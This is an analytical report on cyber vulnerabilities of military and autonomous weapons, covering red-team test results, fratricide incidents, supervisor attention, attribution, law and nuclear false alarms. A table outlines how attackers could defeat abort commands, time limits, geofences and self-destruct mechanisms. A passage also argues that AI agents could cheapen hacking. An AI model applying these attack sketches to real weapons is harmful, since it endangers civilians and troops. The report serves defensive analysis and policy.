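Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unfair because the testers had been given more information and access than a real attacker would have, including details of the system's design. Test organisations and the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, rejected this, saying that the extra help made up for limits on time and money that real attackers don't face.

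If a team starts with inside information, "one hour" is a poor estimate of how long a foreign attacker would need. But inside information doesn't explain why a known flaw was still there or why operators ignored a working alarm.

The testers also faced restrictions that a real enemy would not. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another could not attack a contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon system used it. The tests GAO reviewed didn't cover counterfeit parts, which leaves out much of the supply-chain danger that worries Olejnik. An outsider would probably take longer to get in than the testers did, but would have many ways in that the tests didn't cover.

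Many of the officials who trusted their systems had little evidence that they were secure. Some pointed to the security controls they had installed, and some of their programmes had never had a cybersecurity assessment. The owner of an untested system has much less reason to be confident in it, even though it may be as secure as a tested one.

GAO's findings are also old, and they concern weapons still under development, so the owners may have fixed the flaws before troops received the weapons. GAO doesn't say how many tests ended with the testers in full control. It also counts aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites as weapon systems, so the system that two people took control of within a day may not have been able to fire anything.

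### Past the perimeter

More recent evidence comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its Cyber Assessment Program mostly tests forces already in service, often during large exercises. These tests show how a whole command copes with an intruder, but they reveal less about any single weapon.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers the 2023 fiscal year, describes networks with a fairly strong perimeter and a weak interior. The perimeter, meaning the firewalls, logins and other barriers between a network and the outside world, worked at most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed. But red teams that got past it generally succeeded. DOT&E thought a persistent enemy would very probably get inside eventually.

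Attacks through radio signals are more relevant to drones. These attacks transmit data that disrupts the computer processing it, and are distinct from jamming and spoofing. DOT&E found that "relatively simple" attacks of this kind critically disrupted missions in 2023.

Even a drone without a command link could be exposed to such an attack through its satellite receiver or radar. DOT&E describes disruption but doesn't say that anyone steered a weapon this way. Disruption is also what most field attacks in Ukraine have achieved.

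DOT&E also studied the transponders that help forces tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and developed ways to safely reproduce an attack's effects on aircraft in flight. A false or missing identification could lead an air defence crew to shoot at a friendly aircraft, even if nobody had tampered with the crew's own weapon.

### Harder to break into, or weaker testers?

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, is more encouraging. The programme supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, and its red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there.

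Better defences are one explanation. Navy ships reported more incidents during simulated attacks, which DOT&E attributes to cyber defenders working with the crews and to responses prepared in advance. In 2023, DOT&E had already found that commands almost always did better when retested.

But the red teams may also have become weaker. In 2023, DOT&E said the teams had lost many experienced operators and would need many years to recover. In its report for 2025, it still asked for more resources for them. Both explanations are probably partly true, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because the detailed results are classified.

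The report also describes nine physical security assessments, in which teams found weaknesses at several facilities that could have let an intruder reach the computers inside. Neither a better firewall nor keeping a system off the internet would protect it from someone who can walk into the building.

DOT&E also warns that shared cloud systems concentrate the risks of several missions. This is the common-mode problem on a larger scale. If a drone unit, an artillery unit and their headquarters all rely on the same service, an attacker who compromises it can affect all three without finding a separate flaw in each.

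The report has very little on autonomous weapons. Only one of the 72 events in its summary table is specifically an assessment of AI or machine learning, and methods for attacking AI systems under test were still in development. The exercises were also less severe than a war would be, because commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact effects for fear of ruining the training.

### The Army's new network

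The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is a military network whose serious flaws became unusually public. It links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence companies Anduril and Palantir helped build an early prototype, and Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

On 5 September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed a memo calling for the prototype to be treated as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported that any authorised user could open every application and see all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still needed to assess.

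Chiulli thought speed was part of the cause. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an outdated snapshot of problems it had already dealt with. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That doesn't necessarily contradict the memo, which also covered access rules and other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

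Garciga's account makes Anduril's reply more believable, although the Army also had an interest in defending the project. The memo describes missing safeguards in an early prototype, and nobody has reported an enemy intrusion. The memo is good evidence that a fast project can postpone basic security, but weak evidence of how secure the network was a year later.

By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that security teams scanned software continuously and that every application went through code scans and a technical review before soldiers used it. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

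Automatic quarantine is a clear improvement on an alarm that everyone ignores, but it also creates a new risk. An attacker who could make a harmless application look suspicious might get the network to shut off something that soldiers needed. The Army would have to test quarantine with both real intrusions and false alarms.

The U.S. Army has at least begun to test NGC2 under attack. Its *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a red team hitting units with cyber and electronic attacks during an exercise across two brigades. It would be useful to know how often the team got in and what it could then do.

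An intruder in NGC2 might be able to cause a wrongful attack without controlling any weapon. Soldiers used the system for 26 live-fire howitzer missions during an exercise in Colorado. If an intruder altered the coordinates in such a mission, the crew could accurately shell the wrong place unless someone spotted the change.

Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reported that the new drones soldiers were using at a large desert test in July were not connected to NGC2. An intruder in NGC2 therefore could not have sent those drones commands through it. This separation may not last, since Anduril promotes the network's shared data layer as a way to add new sensors, applications and weapons without rebuilding the underlying system. The Army is now extending NGC2 to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific.

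### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon has been buying weapons faster while shrinking DOT&E, the office that checks them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the posts were filled, so the actual loss of staff was somewhat smaller than those figures suggest.

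Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the office had redundant functions. He later defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His argument has some force, because troops who wait ten years for a thoroughly tested drone are in danger in the meantime.

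GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the cuts were uneven. The Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 civilian posts to 5 but was back to 9 by January 2026, while the whole office had recovered only to 45. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

The remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. One gap was in electronic warfare, a concern given the effects of simple radio attacks in 2023.

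Weapons on the Pentagon's fast track, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps, get the least oversight. Military Times reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only 4 of 19 fast-track programmes had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another acquisition route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

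Late testing is a problem for slower programmes too. Two B-52 bomber upgrade projects each plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has started, when flaws are harder to fix.

GAO has not confirmed any case in which the cuts let a faulty weapon reach troops. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because an office with fewer inspectors is less likely to find such cases.

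The people who use a weapon may not hear about the flaws found in it. In Breaking Defense's *DoD working on cyber ‘warfighter scorecards’ for COCOMs’ weapons systems*, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, said the department analysed weapons but did a poor job of explaining the risks to the commands that rely on them. He wanted those commands to practise fighting without a component that a cyberattack had disabled.

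### Cheaper attacks with AI

AI agents could make hacking cheaper by doing some of the work of skilled people. This would weaken the case that attacks on weapons will stay rare.

The tests that GAO reviewed took place too early to show the effect, but they found default passwords and unfixed flaws that persistent attacks needing few resources would be likely to exploit. An attacker doesn't need a new technique if the owner has left 19 of 20 known problems in place.

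Cheaper attempts help an attacker only if the system allows more of them. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can afford 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the same budget covers 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63%. But if the system locks after 10 failures, the chance stays at about 10% however cheap the attempts are.

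This suggests that AI changes the risk most for systems an attacker can probe repeatedly from far away, such as a contractor's network, a planning computer or an update server. It changes the risk less for a drone in flight, which is within radio range only briefly. But an attacker who captured a drone could use AI to study its software for as long as necessary, then use the results against drones in flight.

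Maschmeyer's argument that attackers must trade speed against control might also need adjusting. A precise attack is slow largely because the attacker has to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves, and AI agents could do some of that work quickly. But they can't easily supply a missing radio signal or a way into a guarded building. Defenders can use AI too, and DOT&E wants AI-enhanced tools for its red teams. These would help owners find the same flaws before attackers do, but the weapons would be more secure only if the owners then fixed them.

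Cheaper attacks would make basic security failures more dangerous than they were when GAO reviewed them. It is much less clear that AI would make it easy for attackers to control a weapon precisely.

### From access to an attack

Breaking into a network, controlling its computers and making a weapon fire are separate achievements. Public evidence from the United States is much stronger for the first two than for making a weapon fire.

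| What the attacker achieves | Public test evidence |
|---|---|
| Gets into the system | Yes, in an hour in one case |
| Copies, changes or deletes data | Yes, by several teams |
| Takes over the operators' terminals | Yes, in at least one test |
| Takes full control of the system under test | Yes, in a day in one case |
| Orders a weapon to attack | No published example |
| Makes an autonomous weapon choose the wrong target | No published example |

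The empty rows don't show that such attacks are impossible. Testers have good safety reasons not to fire a live weapon at the wrong target, and officials would probably classify the result of such a test. "Full control" in the fourth row also doesn't prove that the testers could have fired a weapon, because many weapons can't fire without a physical switch or a separate crew.

There is just as little evidence on whether an attacker could use one flaw against a whole fleet, in which some drones may have newer software or different keys.

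The Pentagon could publish much more about its tests without helping an attacker. GAO has already described test results without naming the weapon. A yearly table could give the number of systems tested, how many were autonomous weapons, and how many were compromised at each step from first access to a simulated wrongful attack. It should also include what the testers knew at the start, how long they had, and whether the attack still worked after the owner tried to fix the flaw.

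The most useful experiment would compare the same autonomous drone with and without a command receiver. Separate red teams of similar skill would spend several months on each version, including its planning computer and update system, trying to send unarmed drones to the wrong target. They would then repeat any successful attack on a whole batch of drones.

If the teams mostly got in through the command receiver, removing it could plausibly halve the chance of a fleet-wide compromise, about the reduction the single-use fleet needed in the earlier calculation. Removing it would achieve little if they mostly got in through updates.

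Failing to hack one drone model wouldn't show that other models are secure. Even if red teams failed to redirect any of 20 models chosen at random, up to about 14% of all models could still be vulnerable to the same teams, with 95% confidence. A single success would be easier to interpret, because it would show that an autonomous weapon can be redirected and which part of the system let the attackers in.

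## Would an error be noticed and stopped before civilians are hurt?

In the best-documented accidents with air defence weapons, the crews could have stopped the attack but didn't. Their information pointed to an enemy missile, and they had very little time to question it. Nobody had hacked these weapons, but the crews would have been under the same pressure if an attacker had fed the weapons false data.

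Supervision is better than it looks from accidents alone, because bad attacks that someone stops are seldom investigated. In 1999 an officer steered a weapon away from a church, and the case is unusual mainly because it became public.

### One minute to doubt the computer

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects and shows the result to a crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were allied aircraft, and three airmen died.

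The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

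The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The classification criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

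Two identification checks failed that night. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that didn't show in the cockpit. The second check used a simpler, unencrypted code that all Coalition aircraft used, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, but people still made the decision to fire.

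On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

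The three teams' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared reports and probably the same blind spots. If each team wrongly saw a missile one time in 100 and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in a million times, but if the second and third teams mostly followed the first, they would all be wrong about one time in 100. An attacker who fooled the first battery might have fooled the other two without attacking them separately.

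Investigators disagreed about how much Patriot was to blame. The US Central Command said Patriot had misidentified the Tornado because the jet's transponder failed, and found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board also blamed Patriot's criteria, crew training and rules for opening fire. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

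Giving operators a greater role in the decision helps only if they have something to check the computer against. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final choice, but they had very little to go on besides the computer's symbol and an unanswered IFF query.

Two mistakes in 11 engagements is 18%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out all the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not fire on. Even if Patriot wrongly classified only one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, 10,000 friendly flights would still produce two false alarms.

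### No time at all

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung away from its target and fired along the line of soldiers beside it, killing nine and injuring more than a dozen.

Early newspaper reports suggested a computer fault, and articles about killer robots still mention the accident. The official finding in early 2008 was a mechanical failure, and the gun had been under manual control. The accident is therefore poor evidence about software that chooses targets, although it shows how quickly people can come to believe a plausible story about a computer.

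It is better evidence about reaction time, because this type of gun fires about 18 shells a second from its two barrels. Even if a soldier with a hand on the emergency stop had realised what was happening and reacted in one second, the gun would have fired about 18 shells by then. For a weapon this fast, the only useful safeguard is one that limits in advance where the barrels can point.

### The second missile

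The US Navy made a similar mistake more than 20 years after the Patriot accidents. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land. The two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected, and rescuers picked them up.

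Roughly a minute later, *Gettysburg* fired at another F/A-18. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people aboard *Gettysburg* ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently for some time, but the sailors on watch didn't know it was failing that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

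The Navy held the captain responsible and said his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that the software problem affecting IFF was not confined to cruisers, and it has spent more than $55 million fixing the wider combat system. The shared flaw created a risk of common-mode failure, since any other ship that had it could have misidentified a friendly jet in the same way.

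The earlier fleet calculation assumed that operators would stop a faulty remotely operated fleet after 15 minutes. *Gettysburg*'s crew was trained and had working radios and another ship's crew close by, yet it still fired again after its first mistake. Fifteen minutes may be reasonable for drones that each find a target every half hour, but it is far too long in a missile attack.

### What experiments say about supervisors

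Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with simulated aircraft controls. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing.

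The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, which seems to be how long people took to stop checking a machine that behaved predictably. When watching for faults was their only job, they caught nearly all of them. This suggests that a supervisor who only has to watch one weapon is more likely to notice an error than an operator who has to run a dozen drones and answer the radio.

Supervisors can also accept a machine's error even when they have the information to spot it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some volunteers a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and some followed its bad advice even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

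Both experiments used volunteers at desks who were in no danger, so the exact rates probably don't transfer to soldiers. Real danger might make people more careful, but it might also make them quicker to shoot. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews believed they were under attack when they fired.

The number of weapons per supervisor may matter even more than attentiveness. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second locks on to a target 500 metres away, which it will hit in ten seconds. If the supervisor needs four seconds to recognise a mistake and abort, he or she must look at the drone's video within the first six. A supervisor with only one drone would already be watching it. A supervisor who checks 12 drones in turn, for two seconds each, returns to each one every 24 seconds, so the chance of looking in time is about 6/24, or 25%, even for someone who never misjudges what the video shows.

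### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone that apparently nobody could supervise in flight was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, as one of a group of about six. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The same day, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded.

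The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians.

The drones had no antennas and gave off no radio signals, and investigators could read the target categories stored on one module. According to the investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to this station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, would choose the exact point to hit.

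That explanation is reasonable, but part of it is inference. Officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Accounts also differ on whether the readable module came from that drone or another. A list of target categories shows what the software could look for, but not that this drone had picked out a tank before it hit the wall. It could have crashed in the same place while following its stored route.

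Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If their computers saved camera frames with the boxes the software drew around objects and the scores it gave them, investigators could see whether the software was choosing tanks, but nobody has published such a record.

The missing antennas probably meant that no abort command could have reached the drone, but such a command probably would not have saved anyone. People had already chosen the petrol station as the target, and a supervisor protects civilians only if the supervisor wants to. The drone's known mistake was failing to get round a building, and a hit on the propane tanks might well have killed more people. Three weeks later, Russian guided bombs struck another petrol station and residential areas in the same city, killing one person and injuring six (Dubovyk, 2026, *1 Dead, 6 Injured in Russian Bomb Strike on Zaporizhzhia*).

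So the strike is good evidence that armies are using weapons they can't recall, but much weaker evidence that software has mistaken civilians for soldiers. Nothing published suggests a hack.

### Four ways to stop a weapon

An owner who wants to stop a bad attack has four main options. An operator can send an abort command, or the designer can build in a time limit, a geographic limit or a self-destruct mechanism. All four can fail if someone has compromised the weapon.

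| Method | What it needs | How an attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command | Someone who notices, and a working link | Jam the link, hide the error from the operator, or alter the software so that it ignores the order |
| Time limit | A clock the attacker can't change | Send false time signals, or reset the timer in software |
| Permitted area | A correct position | Spoof the position, or change the boundary in the mission file |
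| Self-destruct | A correct trigger and a working charge | Block the trigger, or set it off early to destroy the weapon |

The time limit can fail if the drone sets its clock by satellite, as many devices do. False timing is common in the spoofing over Ukraine. A false signal that set the clock back ten minutes could let a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour travel another 30 kilometres. The designer can avoid this by using a counter that starts at launch and takes no outside signal.

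A permitted area needs a safety margin for navigation errors. After ten minutes without a good fix, the cheap inertial sensor described earlier allows a false position to drift by 1.8 kilometres before triggering an alarm. If the nearest homes are one kilometre outside the permitted area, the drone could reach them while its computer still placed it inside. The user would have to shrink the area until its edge was farther from the homes than the possible error. In a town, the remaining area may contain nothing worth attacking.

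Self-destruction stops the attack but still causes an explosion, which is usually fine over open fields. Over a city, it may be better for the drone to disarm its warhead and fall, although it can still hurt someone and the enemy may recover it intact. An attacker who learns how to trigger either safeguard can bring down a whole fleet.

If one computer runs the navigation, the timer, the boundary and the self-destruct mechanism, an attacker who compromises it can disable all four. A safer design puts the limits in a small separate circuit that has its own clock, can't be updated wirelessly and can only cut power to the detonator. An attacker who controlled the main computer could still crash the drone into a house, but the warhead shouldn't explode.

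A circuit of this kind limits how long and how far a mistake can go, but even a perfect one can't tell a bus from a truck. Civilians inside those limits still depend on the recognition software or a person watching to protect them.

### A hack, a fault or an order

If a drone hits a school, the crater looks much the same whether an enemy altered the drone's software, the software failed or the user chose the school as a target. The army using the drone can also blame hackers for a strike it intended, or it may call a hack a malfunction to avoid admitting a weakness.

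Flight logs can help distinguish jamming from spoofing. To tell a hack from a fault or a deliberate strike, investigators also need records from before the flight.

| Record | After an attack | After a fault | After a deliberate strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission file compared with headquarters' copy | Differs if someone altered it | Usually matches | Matches, and gives the school as the target |
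| Installed software compared with the approved version | Differs if someone altered it | Usually matches | Matches |
| Saved camera frames | May show a decoy or a printed pattern | Show an ordinary object with a wrong label | Show the object the user wanted |

A drone may have been attacked even if its mission file and software match the official copies. False radio signals don't change either one, and if an attacker tampered with the official update, the drone's copy will still match it. An attacker who controls the software can also make it write a false log. Investigators can trust the log more if a separate recorder keeps it and the main computer can't rewrite old entries.

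Some evidence sounds incriminating but proves little. Suppose 5% of wrongful strikes come from hacks and the rest from faults, and that the drone's computer restarts unexpectedly before 80% of the hacked strikes and 40% of the faulty ones. After a restart, the chance of a hack is:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = about 10%

Now suppose investigators find altered software after 60% of hacks but only 0.5% of faults. If they find it after a crash, the same calculation gives about an 86% chance that the cause was a hack. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why investigators should look for evidence that a fault would hardly ever produce, and why an odd crash alone shouldn't persuade anyone that there was a hack.

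The Tornado inquiry had extensive evidence, including the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. The board said it could not have got such an accurate picture without the US Army's help, but it could still only identify a power failure as the most likely reason the transponder was silent. In the F/A-18 case, Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, and the published summary didn't explain why the operators mistook the plane for a missile.

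Those were accidents between allies. After a strike on an enemy's city, one side usually holds the wreckage and the other holds the mission file, and neither has much reason to share. The public may wait a long time for an explanation, while governments have to respond within hours or days. Waiting that long for an explanation would be especially dangerous between nuclear powers. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist calls for international rules that include authority to investigate such incidents. Even with that authority, investigators would still need the weapon's owner to have kept its logs.

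### Who answers for a redirected weapon

A hacker can't legally put all the blame on whoever launched the weapon. *Scenario 27*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, analyses four hypothetical missile attacks in which State A launches the missiles and State B has skilled hackers.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Under the scenario's reading of this definition, someone who redirects a weapon at the enemy, knowing that it will do violent harm, has launched a new attack, even if their motive is good.

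In one scenario, state B expects a missile to kill its civilians, so it takes control of the missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in state A. B has broken the ban on attacking civilians, even though it was trying to save its own. The treaty requires a state to protect its own people from attacks, but only by taking feasible steps, and the scenario's lawyers don't count an unlawful attack as feasible.

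A state that hacks a weapon also has duties if the weapon crashes on its own territory. In another case, A and B struggle for control of a missile, and it crashes in a neighbourhood in B. Investigators can't tell who controlled it at the last moment when someone could have prevented the harm. A's launch was an attack, but B's hack wasn't, because B didn't direct it against its adversary. B may still have broken its duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Under the scenario's analysis, B also violated their right to life, because it interfered with a missile in flight without being sure it could control the missile.

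By that reasoning, Ukraine isn't attacking anyone when its Lima system makes Russian missiles miss and come down elsewhere in the country. Ukraine would still have to take care over where they might fall. That seems manageable when the alternative is a direct hit on a city, but diverting a missile from an empty field towards a town would be very hard to justify.

The state that launched the weapon must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it learns that the target isn't. It may also have to protect the weapon from hackers. The scenario supports this reading but acknowledges that states haven't explicitly accepted such a duty. No army can make its software impossible to hack, so the duty would require only realistic measures. A password that testers can guess in nine seconds would probably not meet that standard.

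Other points are still in dispute:

- **Whether a state must try to divert an incoming missile.** Lawyers have traditionally understood the duty to protect one's own civilians as covering steps taken beforehand, such as building shelters. Some now argue that it extends to hacking a missile in flight.
- **Who is responsible when control is unclear.** One legal manual suggests that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible. Another view divides responsibility according to what each side could have predicted.
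- **Whether carelessness counts if someone else causes the harm.** In the scenario's last case, A mistakenly aims at civilians because of poor intelligence. B, unaware of the mistake, shifts the missile slightly within the same neighbourhood so that it can accuse A of a war crime. B has clearly violated its own people's right to life. But A might escape responsibility for its poor checks, because B's interference caused the actual deaths.
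- **Whether a user may steer a weapon away from civilians into an empty civilian place.** A learns that its missile is heading for a home and diverts it to an empty parking lot. The scenario treats this as a new attack on a civilian object, and therefore apparently unlawful, while admitting that A was also obliged to call off the first attack. Other lawyers regard the diversion as simply cancelling or continuing the original attack.

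The parking lot case matters to anyone designing an abort function, because a drone that cancels its attack still has to come down somewhere. The strict reading would discourage designers from choosing an empty place in advance. It is more sensible in practice to say that diverting a weapon solely to spare civilians cancels the attack, though the scenario's lawyers have a point that this brings motive back into the definition.

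All four missiles in the scenario have a link through which someone can redirect them, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons that nobody can reach after launch. The duty to cancel an attack has little practical effect for those weapons. A court might then ask whether the user should have chosen a weapon that couldn't be recalled, given how many civilians were nearby. The scenario also leaves out the Baltic problem, in which a redirected weapon lands in a country that isn't fighting in the war.

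### Testing the supervisors

An army could test fairly cheaply whether its supervisors catch errors by having operators run simulated attacks on their normal equipment while testers secretly insert wrong targets. Some of these errors would mimic ordinary faults. Others would mimic a hack in which the attacker has made the map, the label and the drone's reported position all agree, so that only the video shows the mistake.

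Errors in the test would have to be rare, because people watch more closely when they expect trouble. If the operators caught all of 30 independent errors, the testers could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10%. With one error in every 100 attacks, that would take 3,000 simulated attacks, or 50 hours of testing at one minute each. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 500 hours, which would still cost little compared with a weapons programme.

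Testers would also have to count the legitimate attacks that operators aborted. An operator who aborts every attack will catch every error, but a commander under pressure will soon tell that operator to stop doing so. Repeating the test with one, four and 12 drones per operator would show how quickly supervision gets worse as drones are added, and cutting the video link in some runs would show how much supervision depends on video.

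Records from real operations would be even more convincing. Armies could publish how many attacks operators called off after the software had locked on to a target, how many of those decisions later proved right, and how many wrongful attacks went ahead. If operators almost never called off an attack, the software might be very good or the operators might have stopped checking, and whether they caught the inserted errors would show which.

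## Could a cyberattack reach nuclear forces themselves?

Nobody has publicly shown that a hacker could fire a nuclear weapon, and anyone who tried would have to get past codes, crews and physical locks. A false warning is a more plausible danger, because it could lead a president to give a real launch order. Ordinary faults have caused several false warnings, and people caught all the publicly known ones in time.

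### Two views of nuclear hacking

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) argue that engineers designed the first nuclear systems before anyone worried about hackers, and that each new digital part may add a way in. They list 13 areas that an attacker might exploit, including targeting files, weather data and links between command centres.

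Unal and Lewis worry more that leaders will trust false data than that a hacker will launch a nuclear weapon. They also point out that malicious software can stay hidden for years, so a government may not know whether someone has compromised its weapons.

Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, reaches a similar conclusion in *Hacking the Bomb* (2018). He separates attacks meant to cause a launch or explosion from attacks meant to stop weapons from working. Rival states have much more reason to try the second kind, since few governments would want to set off an enemy's missiles.

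Much of the evidence for this view is indirect. Unal and Lewis cite break-ins at defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which show that spies can steal plans but not that they can launch a weapon. They also cite reports that the United States got into parts of North Korea's missile programme and made tests fail. That may be true, but new missiles often fail without sabotage.

American commanders are more confident. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the country's nuclear forces were "safe, secure, effective, and credible", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command said at the same hearing that the military needs purpose-built satellites for nuclear command because commercial companies can't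 easily provide an equivalent.

The reasons for confidence are that nuclear systems are isolated, use several independent channels and coded locks, and rely on people who can refuse to act. Old equipment also helps. Part of the American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and these are hard to attack over the internet. But old equipment breaks, and it often can't run modern encryption or keep a good record of who has used it, so modernisation can make a system more secure even though it adds software.

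Commanders take the threat seriously. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, named cyber as his top concern in his first public speech as commander, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Top of “Threat Vector” List For STRATCOM Commander*. The two sides are partly talking about different events: a launch by an outsider, and a genuine order based on false data.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing. The warning came from simulated attack data that had got into the live system.

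This was a mistake, but an intruder who could insert data at the same point might have produced the same screens. Officers resolved the situation because they could bypass the computer that was wrong and check the sensors directly. The Air Force later built a separate facility so that engineers could run tests away from the live system.

In June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was turning some zeros into twos. The same thing happened three days later.

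The satellites and radars were working normally both times. The error entered between the sensors and the commanders, so adding more sensors would not have prevented it. A standard error check, which the messages lacked, would probably have caught a random fault. But an attacker who altered the data could recalculate a simple check to match, so protecting the messages from an attacker requires authentication with a secret key.

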